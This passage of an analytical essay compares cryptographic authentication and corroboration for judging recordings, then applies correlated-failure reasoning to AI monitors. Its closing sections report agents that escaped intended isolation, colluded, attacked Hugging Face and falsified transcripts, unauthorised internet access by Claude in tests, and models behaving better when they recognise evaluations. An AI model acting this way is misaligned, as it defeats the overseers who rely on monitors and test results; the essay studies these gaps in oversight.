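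Some legal scholars want stronger measures. Under one proposal, courts would admit videos only when a witness can confirm what they show, which would have excluded the bank robbery pictures. Under another, judges would decide whether a recording is authentic and tell jurors not to question it. Diamantis and colleagues reject both, and compare blanket exclusion to the old bans on witnesses. They also see little use in new penalties for presenting deepfakes in court, because perjury is already a crime and courts can't punish undetectable forgeries.

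The federal judiciary has moved cautiously. In August 2025 it published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence and took public comments until February 2026. The draft would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert. It covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed, so it would not help with forged recordings.

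The judiciary's advisory committee drafted an addition to Rule 901 for suspected deepfakes but held it in reserve. Under that draft, the party challenging a recording would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find generative AI had fabricated it. The party offering the recording would then have to convince the judge that it was probably genuine. This is harder than the present test, which requires the judge to decide only whether a jury could find the recording genuine.

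Appeals courts in Illinois in 2020 and Virginia in 2023 rejected arguments that recordings should be excluded just because deepfakes exist. They did so because there was no evidence of tampering.

### A perfect fake in front of a jury

Diamantis and colleagues illustrate their argument with a car crash. A woman films her dog doing a trick and accidentally records a collision in the background, with the traffic light showing green for the plaintiff. She testifies that she didn't notice the crash, and she hands over her phone with the file still on it. AI could have generated the whole video, but she has no connection to either driver and no apparent reason to forge it and then commit perjury.

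This example is persuasive almost entirely because of the witness. If the video came from the plaintiff's own dashboard camera and nobody else saw the crash, a deepest fake would look just the same. The jury would again have to decide which driver was lying, and the video would add little to the plaintiff's word. Diamantis and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that any exclusion should apply only to evidence from people with a plausible motive to lie.

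Treating video like testimony also harms some people more than others. Rini points out that phone recordings of police violence have let Black Americans confront a public that did not believe them. If jurors can trust such a video only as much as they trust the person who filmed it, they must again weigh that person's word against a police officer's.

Diamantis and colleagues are untroubled by the possibility that jurors will come to distrust all recordings, and call this "the system working as intended", because jurors are supposed to bring their experience of the world into court. But the prosecution in a criminal trial has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so general distrust of recordings would help guilty defendants as well as those framed with a fake.

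The historical argument also has a gap. Courts still routinely use photographs as evidence after more than a century of forgery, but that doesn't show that juries caught the forgeries, since nobody can count the ones that succeeded. A leading treatise on federal procedure, which Diamantis and colleagues quote, says that federal courts rarely exclude photographs and finds no sign that editing software has made the courts more careful.

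### What readers lack

Diamantis and colleagues are also optimistic about the general public. They expect people to learn not to believe every video they see, just as people learned not to believe everything they read online. As evidence of growing awareness, they report that mentions of deepfakes are doubling every two years in books and every year in the news. This suggests that more people have heard of deepfakes, but not that they have become better at judging which videos are real.

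Readers also lack most of the safeguards that the courtroom argument relies on. A court can order the woman to hand over her phone and answer questions under oath. The other driver's lawyer has a strong motive to find flaws in the video and months to look for them. Someone who sees the bridge video in a social media feed has none of these safeguards and may share it within seconds.

Reporters do some of this work for readers, but they can't compel anyone to cooperate. When people doubted the photograph of McConnell in rehabilitation, other pictures from the same day might have settled the matter, but no fact-checker could order his office to produce them. Even Minnesota's prosecutors had to wait months for federal evidence in the Pretti case.

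Unlike a jury, a reader can wait before judging a recording, because only a trial has to end in some decision. Waiting protects against fakes, but it also helps anyone who wants to keep a genuine recording from having an effect.

### When politicians cry fake

In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents claimed that he was dead and the video was computer-generated. According to Rini, the accusation contributed to a failed coup, although Bongo later reappeared and the video was probably genuine.

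Accusations like this don't show how often the liar's dividend works. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured this in five survey experiments, published in 2024, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched video of real scandals involving politicians, then saw a made-up response from the politician. Some responses falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by rallying supporters against opponents. In others, the politician apologised or stayed silent.

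When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician and worked better than apology or silence. The gains appeared among supporters of different parties. When participants had watched a video of the scandal, the denials had little effect. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

The result for video is encouraging, but it concerns politicians' own denials, which viewers may discount as self-serving. Warnings from other people may do more damage. Harris cites a 2021 study by Ternovski and colleagues in which warnings about deepfakes made people less willing to believe genuine videos. A politician who wants to discredit a recording might therefore do better to let others spread general alarm about deepfakes first.

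Schiff, Schiff and Bueno also ran their experiments before realistic AI video was widely available. If Rini is right, denials should work better against video as people encounter more fakes. Repeating the experiments with the same scandals would test this.

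## Which approach holds up as forgers improve

If people distrust recordings more as fakes spread, they will need other reasons to believe the genuine ones. A valid signature or a second source can provide one. Likelihood ratios put both on the same scale, so we can compare how the strength of each changes as forging gets easier. No one seems to have published a test of both approaches on the same real and forged cases, so the comparison depends mostly on argument and invented figures, with a few real cases to check them against.

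### What a broken signature is worth

The likelihood ratio of a valid signature is

P(valid | genuine) / P(valid | forged)

The likelihood ratio for a passing signature is the share of genuine pictures that carry one divided by the share of forged pictures that do. The first share can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the forgers' success rate. If 2% of forged pictures carry a signature that passes, the ratio is at most 50. If someone sells the forging method as a cheap service and half of all forgeries pass, the ratio is at most 2.

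| Forgeries that pass | Highest possible ratio | Chance a signed picture is genuine, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2% | 50 | 98% | 85% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 18% |

The right starting point depends on where the pictures come from. Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. The share of fakes in what a newsroom receives may be higher or lower.

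A break lowers the value of every file that relies on the same system, including files that no forger has touched. The passer-by who photographed the bridge has a valid signature, but it now barely distinguishes her picture from one that somebody bought online.

The extent of the damage depends on what the attacker obtained. Goedecke explains that each camera has its own key, so a thief who extracts one can imitate only that camera. If an intermediate certificate's key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke the certificate and issue another. The root key at the top of the chain is far more valuable, and replacing it would take years, so manufacturers keep it offline and rarely use it. The Nikon and Pixel forgeries didn't need a leaked key. The flaw was in the product, so any unpatched unit of an affected model could sign a fake.

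Trusted timestamps can limit the damage. A picture stamped before anyone could have exploited the flaw keeps its value as evidence, as long as the timestamp itself is sound and investigators can work out when the flaw became usable.

### Paying once or paying for every event

Once a signing system is broken, forgers can use it for any number of forgeries, but they usually have to defeat corroboration again for each event. Fooling the witnesses and altering the sensor log at one bridge, for example, does little to help them fake an attack on a dam in another country.

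Suppose it costs $1 million to break a signing system and $10 to sign each fake afterwards, while defeating the corroboration for one event costs $50,000. For a single event, corroboration is cheaper to defeat. For 21 or more events, breaking the signing system costs less in total. If 10,000 customers split the cost of the break and make one fake each, each fake costs $110. But if AI reduced the cost of defeating corroboration to $500 per event, a forger would need more than 2,000 events before breaking the signing system became cheaper.

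The comparison therefore depends on which of the forger's costs AI reduces.

| What the forger needs | Likely effect of better AI |
|---|---|
| Convincing content | The cost falls steeply. |
| False identities | Writing biographies, posts and websites gets much cheaper, though platforms can still charge for accounts or check passports. |
| Consistency between fakes | The cost is falling as models learn to render one scene from several viewpoints. |
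| Physical presence | The cost changes little, because someone still has to put missile parts in a schoolyard or meet a reporter on the riverbank. |
| Records made earlier | A forger still can't go back and add a page to an archive's old copy of a website. |
| Access to other people's systems | The cost probably falls, since AI helps attackers find software flaws, but the forger still has to break into each system unnoticed. |

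Research on generated video and propaganda sites supports the first three rows. The other three rest on arguments about what AI can't easily replace, and the last is the least certain.

Earlier records protect only against a forger who starts after they were made. Young and colleagues expect forgers to build persuasive "synthetic histories" over time by combining real, anticipated and staged events. A traffic sensor's log is safer because its operator keeps it for an unrelated purpose and the forger can't write to it.

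Corroboration also loses its advantage when one party controls the sources. An army that holds both riverbanks can silence witnesses, seize the sensor and admit only friendly reporters. It needs to establish that control just once, so adding sources from inside the area can raise confidence only up to a limit set by the chance that the army controls them all.

### A public event with many witnesses

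A daytime strike on a city bridge leaves evidence with unconnected people and organizations, such as drivers, hospital staff and a satellite company. Corroboration should work well here, and it can answer questions that a signature on a video can't.

The missile strike on the school in Minab shows the difference between authenticating a file and corroborating a claim. President Trump disputed whose missile it was, calling the Tomahawk "very generic", according to CBS News. A perfect signature on Iran's video could not have settled that dispute, but the US military's preliminary findings were strong evidence.

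The case also shows a weakness of corroboration. The photographs of the fragments and the video both came from Iranian media. Until evidence arrived from outside Iran, an investigator with many pictures might still have had little protection against forgery by a single government.

### A private conversation with one recording

Suppose an engineer secretly records her manager ordering her to destroy a bridge's inspection reports. Nobody else is in the room. Door logs and calendars may confirm that the two met, but they can't show what the manager said.

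A signature may be the best evidence available here. If the engineer's recording starts with a 50% chance of being genuine, a valid signature could raise that to 98% when only 2% of forgeries pass the check. If the signature system is broken and half of forgeries pass, a valid signature could raise the chance to no more than 67%, and there are few other sources to make up the difference.

Details in the recording can help a little. If the manager mentions a crack in the third pier and inspectors later find one, the recording becomes more credible only if the engineer couldn't have known about the crack when she made the recording, since otherwise she could have mentioned the crack in a forgery. A trusted timestamp from before the inspection would make that test more useful.

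The signature has to come from suitable hardware. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras and recorders can't provide high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to build in a secure enclave, a protected area for sensitive operations. Even then, a forger could play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and get a valid signature by recording it, just as they could by photographing a fake image on a screen.

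The engineer may also fear that the signature will identify her. Goedecke expects whistleblowers to remove such records, as they should already remove ordinary metadata, but thinks attribution helps them on balance because they can use it to rebut claims that AI made the recording. A whistleblower who removes the record can no longer do so. Single-use certificates like the Pixel's partly avoid this conflict, if nothing else in the file identifies her.

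### The first hour of breaking news

The bridge video reaches an editor at 14:05. Software can check a signature almost at once, while the next satellite image won't arrive until 16:00 and the sensor company may not answer the phone. Authentication is clearly faster if the video has a signature to check.

Usually a picture has no signed record. If signed pictures were as rare in the editor's inbox as they are at the image-analysis site FotoForensics, she would receive fewer than one in every 1,000 pictures. Wider adoption would help only if the records survived. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the chance that a checker can still recover it after the processing a file normally goes through. If half of all genuine pictures carried signatures with a durability of 0.9, 45% of genuine pictures would reach the editor with usable records, and the other 55% would need other checks.

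An attacker can also choose when to disrupt a validation service. Young and colleagues describe attacks that overload one just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. A one-hour outage might do little harm in a court case but could cover the whole period in which a false report spreads.

The editor can still corroborate quickly by telephoning a shopkeeper near the bridge whose number the newsroom already has, which may take ten minutes. She should also work out exactly which claims need support. Jia and colleagues imagine a newsroom receiving a video in which part of the scene is real, part is generated and someone has replaced the soundtrack. With a video like that, the shopkeeper might confirm the explosion but not the voices.

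Jia and colleagues also argue that the strength of the evidence should match the consequences of acting on it. At 14:15, for example, the editor could report that a witness heard an explosion and that the cause is unknown. No measurement comparable to FotoForensics' count exists for how well either approach performs in the first hour.

### A phone call from a supposed executive

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a "confidential transaction". He was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call, according to Fortune (2024). Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes a police superintendent who said everyone else on the call was an impersonation, made with video and audio from YouTube.

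The employee sent HK$200 million, about US$26 million, in 15 transfers. Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. The extra faces on the call had added no independent support, and he checked with headquarters, which could provide it, only after he had sent the money.

A fraud against Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, was more elaborate. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that fraudsters then cloned a senior lawyer's voice to confirm the request by phone.

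Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, describes the other confirmations, citing a Milan court's seizure decree. The supposed lawyer sent a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper. Someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive told the bank's head of finance to expect a request from Molesini. The real Molesini then made that request, as the head of finance had been told to expect, and the transfers began.

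Checking the caller's identity would not have helped the head of finance, because the caller really was Molesini, whom someone had deceived into making a false claim. If the bank had required a digital signature on every order, Molesini could have signed these orders honestly, and the signatures would have been valid.

Fideuram sent about €95 million in three days. According to Williams, Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, reported the transfers as suspicious on the third day. The fraudsters had supplied the confirmations Fideuram received but did not control BPI's checks. Reuters' sources instead credit Fideuram with spotting the irregularities quickly. Fideuram recovered more than half of the money, and the two reports put the amount still missing at about €36 million and €39.5 million.

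US prosecutors described a similar method in November 2026, when they charged three people with taking about $129 million from companies. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) summarises the indictment. The defendants allegedly emailed accounting staff in a chief executive's name, used AI to imitate the executive on a call, and told the staff to contact a lawyer whom the group also impersonated. One defendant allegedly had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

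These remain allegations, and extradition requests for all three defendants are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Heaton argues in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) that the second voice was meant to stop anyone from checking.

### Who chooses the second channel

A second channel is useful only if the fraudster doesn't control it. The employee should end the call and ring the executive on a number from the company directory or an old contract, not one the caller provided.

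Suppose that before any check, a payment request is equally likely to be real or fraudulent:

- **The voice sounds right.** This is certain if the executive is real and happens in 90% of frauds, so the ratio is about 1.1. The chance that the request is real rises to 53%.
- **The caller's lawyer confirms it.** A real lawyer would do so, and a fraudster's accomplice always does. The ratio is 1, and the chance stays at 53%.
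- **The executive confirms it on a known number.** A real executive answers and confirms 95% of the time, while a fraudster manages to intercept the call 1% of the time. The ratio is 95, and the chance rises to 99%.

The call also has to reach the person whose authority the payment depends on. Fideuram's head of finance could have called Molesini on his usual number and still got a confirmation, because Molesini believed the request was real. Molesini himself needed to call Intesa's chief executive. Williams reports that the message came from a different number from the one Molesini knew, so he could have checked by calling the number he had.

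The indictment in the American case says the group targeted thousands of companies, but there is no public count of how many avoided a loss by calling back. The argument for calling back is therefore based on how the frauds worked.

Companies can add authentication more easily than the public can. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* mentions fraud prevention as one use for authentication. A company could give a signing key to everyone who may approve payments and refuse any order without a valid signature. An unsigned order would then be suspicious, unlike an unsigned photograph on the internet. Staff would still need to call the right person, because an executive who has been deceived can sign a fraudulent order.

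### Coverage, cost and wrongful rejection

| | Authentication | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Files from participating devices or companies, if their records survive | Claims about events that left other evidence |
| Speed | Usually seconds, once a record is available | Minutes for a telephone call, but sometimes months for official records |
| Cost | High for manufacturers and platforms to set up, but very low per file | Low to start, but investigators have to do new work for each claim |
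| Privacy | A record can reveal a device, time or place | Questions to other people can expose a confidential source |
| True material it may reject | Unsigned files and files with expired certificates | Events that only one person saw or recorded |

Stricter corroboration can mean rejecting many true reports. Suppose an editor has three independent sources, each of which covers 60% of real events. If she requires all three to confirm a report, she will reject 78% of true ones. Requiring only two reduces that to 35%, but makes it easier for a forger to get a false report through.

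Requiring authentication would currently exclude too much real evidence. An editor who accepted only signed photographs would reject nearly every genuine one. Requiring signatures suits a company's payments, but it would be a poor rule for pictures of a war.

### Why authentication is still worth having

The best argument for authentication starts with scale, because software can check the signatures on a million pictures, far more than a newspaper could send investigators to examine. A signature that only skilled attackers can forge is also useful against ordinary fakery until someone starts selling a way to forge it.

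Coverage may improve too. California's AI Transparency Act, as summarized by Young and colleagues, will require large platforms to retain compatible provenance records from January 2027, where technically feasible. From 2028, it will require manufacturers of cameras and recorders sold in the state to let users add provenance data. Young and colleagues warn that the law may also lead platforms to display older, unsigned metadata that anyone can edit, so its effect on reliability is less certain than its effect on coverage.

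Authentication can also support corroboration by helping to show that two recordings came from different devices. The public can't tell this from two Pixel signatures or two Apple reference images, because both systems prevent people outside the companies from linking pictures to a phone. But if one picture has a valid Google signature and the other a valid Apple signature, a forger needs two devices or a way to defeat both systems. If 2% of forgeries pass each system and the failures are independent, only 0.04% will pass both, and the combined ratio can reach 2,500.

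Both pictures could still come from one person with two phones photographing a convincing fake on a screen. An investigator would need to speak to the photographers to find out whether there were two of them.

### People with nobody to back them up

Corroboration is slow, and the delay can decide an election or give an army time to destroy evidence. It also favours well-connected people and places. A minister can back a denial with colleagues, official records and a press officer, while a prisoner who films a beating may have only the video. Editors who demand a second source may reject the video and print the denial.

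The same bias applies to places. A bridge in a remote village may have none of the cameras, journalists and frequent satellite coverage that a bridge in a capital city has, so a lack of confirmation there is much weaker evidence that the strike didn't happen.

Corroboration also depends on authentication in a broad sense. If forgers can easily fake reference points such as the satellite image and the sensor log, three sources that seem separate may all be their work. This is the most serious argument against replacing signatures with corroboration.

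### Combining signatures with other sources

Corroboration should hold up better than authentication wherever forgers can't tamper with some of the sources, because breaking one system doesn't automatically defeat the others. This doesn't apply to the engineer's recording, for which a signature may be almost the only evidence. It also isn't a reason to discard signatures when other sources are available.

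Suppose the chance of a strike on the bridge starts at 1%. A signed video from the right location multiplies the odds by 50 before the signing system breaks and by 2 afterwards. A sensor log and a witness each multiply the odds by 10, and both are independent of the video and of each other.

| Evidence | Chance of a strike before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Signed video only | 34% | 2% |
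| Sensor log and witness | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 98% | 67% |

Breaking the signing system weakens the combined case, but much less than it weakens the video alone. Another independent source with a ratio of 25 would restore the combined probability to 98%. More videos signed under the broken system might add almost nothing, because the forger could sign those too.

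## Why several AI monitors can miss the same thing

Extra AI monitors may add little evidence that an AI system has behaved well, just as extra videos add little if they were signed under a broken system. Suppose the company that runs the bridge's traffic sensor has an AI agent rewrite the sensor's software overnight, and the agent reports that every test passed. An engineer wants to know whether the agent switched off a failing test, but the log runs to thousands of pages, so she has another AI model read it. Her evidence is a report by one AI, a log of that AI's actions, and a verdict by a second AI.

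In a typical monitoring setup, one AI model reviews another's actions and its written reasoning about what to do, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report that drew on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. AI models now do some of the reading at all three stages.

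The engineer could use three monitors instead of one. How much that helps depends on whether the monitors miss the same problems. Software engineers studied this question long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. The method is only as reliable as promised if separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published the results in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

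Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

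Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, that would have happened about 127 times. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, while independent failures would have produced less than one such case in the whole million. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

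The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people go wrong in the same places.

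The experiment tested only short programs for one problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but did not call them useless. Interest in these systems has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

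### Three monitors with one blind spot

Suppose three AI monitors read the agent's log and each misses 20% of problems. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same problem 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as a kind of sabotage that none of them learned to recognise. That cause defeats all three monitors on 10% of problems. On the other 90%, each monitor separately misses one problem in nine, which keeps its total at 20%. The chance that all three miss a problem is then

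0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

About 101 problems in 1,000 now get past all the monitors, instead of 8. The engineer could not detect this from any single monitor's record, because each monitor still misses 20% of problems.

| Share of each monitor's misses with a shared cause | Three monitors all miss | Ten monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
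| All | 20% | 20% |

Using ten AI monitors instead of three barely helps if their misses have a common cause, just as extra witnesses barely help if one forger may control them all.

The engineer can measure shared misses by planting known problems in logs and counting how many get past every monitor. This works if shared misses are common. To be 95% sure that fewer than one problem in a million gets past every monitor, she would have to plant about three million and see every one caught. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to N-version programming in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either.

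### How often language models make the same mistake

Shared mistakes are more informative than shared right answers, as they are with databases that may have copied each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used published results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and for 349 models on 12,032.

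Each question in the first set had three wrong options, so when two models both answered wrongly, they would have matched a third of the time by guessing. On average they matched 60% of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

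Kim and colleagues also used 20 language models to rank job applicants, in a simulation where each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants presumably suited none of the jobs, so the 20% doesn't reflect error alone. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

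A monitor has a similar difficulty with an agent whose reasoning resembles its own. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

Goel and colleagues studied the same problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance, given how accurate they are:

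similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both will pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed the expected agreement by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity score of about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The actual measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers score as more similar than they would on their final choices alone.

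Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and Kim and colleagues found the same trend using their own method.

### What a panel of AI judges is worth

Some developers have several models vote on whether an output is good. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

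k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors have a correlation of 0, and as one vote if the correlation is 1. Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel counted as 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes.

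Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, while a simple independent model would predict 99.99%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers.

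Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the only standard was what most people thought. But Kohli found a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, when the judges chose the better of two AI responses. Two other studies used the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts to create 21 judges of product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten judges compare pairs of responses.

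| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Limit for any number of similar judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

A panel can still be worth having. The one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, unlike Kohli's.

These figures also suggest that the three-monitor example is plausible. If half of each monitor's misses are shared, the correlation between two monitors' misses is 0.44. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the same calculation gives about a 9% chance that all three miss a problem. But judging sentences is a different task from reading an agent's log, and none of these studies measured how often monitors miss the same misbehaviour.

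### Where the shared mistakes come from

Researchers suspect several causes but can't say how much each contributes, because they mostly compare finished models and rarely get to train two that differ in only one respect.

The most obvious possible cause is shared training data. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, so a common misconception there can end up in all of them. A model trained on another model's outputs can also pick up that model's mistakes directly.

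Training methods may also narrow the range of answers. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which models wrote code that varied less than the code they had learned from. The code varied even less when the models had been further trained on human ratings, a method most large developers use.

Prompts can make monitors alike too. If the engineer asks three monitors to look for stolen data, all three may miss that the agent switched off a test. But different prompts are not enough to make monitors independent. In *SynthAVE*, two judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new family added much more independence than a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors remained after changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training.

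Capability may be the most troubling cause of shared errors. In the set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised two models' rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 14 points, from 60% to 74%. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this increase, since good models will all give the same "wrong" answer when the key is wrong. Better models may also have stopped making the careless mistakes that differed between them, and now fail only on questions that are hard for all of them. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that testing their programs had caught the faults unique to one programmer and left the common ones.

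A team of individually better monitors could therefore perform worse if they share a larger fraction of their misses. Three monitors that each miss 20% of problems, with a quarter of those misses shared, will all miss the same 5.4% of problems. Three that each miss only 10%, but with 60% of those misses shared, will all miss the same 6.0%.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

Developers also try to make the agent itself trustworthy, so that the monitors have less to catch. They combine several alignment techniques (methods for getting an AI system to behave as intended), hoping that one will work where another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth.

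*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far seven representative alignment techniques share the same failure modes. It considers seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

Two common training techniques can fail in the same way. In one, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to earn higher ratings. In the other, an AI does the rating, guided by written principles. The second may correct for careless human raters, but both reward behaviour that looks good to a rater, so a model that behaves well only during training could get through both. A monitor trained with these techniques might have the same weakness.

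Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual, so it can identify techniques that are likely to fail together but can't give the probability of a joint failure. Calculations like the one for three monitors require that probability.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through a software repository that all the agents could use and that was not designed to keep its users apart. They used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how OpenAI's software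 would score their work.

One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Treating the 1,200 runs as separate observations of agent behavior would have meant counting that agent's plans many times, much as a reader might count the Pravda network's sites as separate sources. These agents were taking a test, and METR doesn't report that any monitors communicated. But a developer who runs several monitors on shared infrastructure is also relying on isolation that may not exist.

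The transcripts were unreliable too. Agents wrongly believed the scoring software would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found falsified passages, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Monitors that read the same falsified transcript start with the same false information, however differently they were trained.

METR's own investigation depended on AI. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They also depended on OpenAI for the data. OpenAI supplied a fuller set after the researchers pointed out gaps, but a small fraction of the activity was still missing.

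Several monitors can all miss the same incident if the search that selects their transcripts leaves it out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which an AI agent looked for tests where Claude might have reached the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Staff noticed that set only while gathering material for METR.

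Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review identified the same four cases as serious, and no others. This is much better evidence than the first search, but Claude never saw the other 98% of the transcripts. If the scan missed a case, more AI reviewers reading the same 9.2 million transcripts would have missed it too.

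### When a model suspects a test

Much of the evidence that a model is safe comes from watching it in tests, and a model that recognises a test could behave better there than in real use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Suppose one model switches off failing tests in half of its real tasks but never when it recognises a safety test, while a reliable model never switches them off. If the first model recognises all ten safety tests an engineer runs, both models will pass, so ten clean results won't help the engineer distinguish them.

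| How the bad model recognises tests | Chance that it passes all ten | Likelihood ratio in favour of a reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| It never does | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| It recognises each one separately, with a 90% chance | 60% | 1.7 |
| All ten share a giveaway, which it has a 90% chance of noticing | 90% | 1.1 |

More tests would eventually expose the model in the second row, but in the third row, a thousand more tests with the same giveaway would leave the ratio at 1.1.

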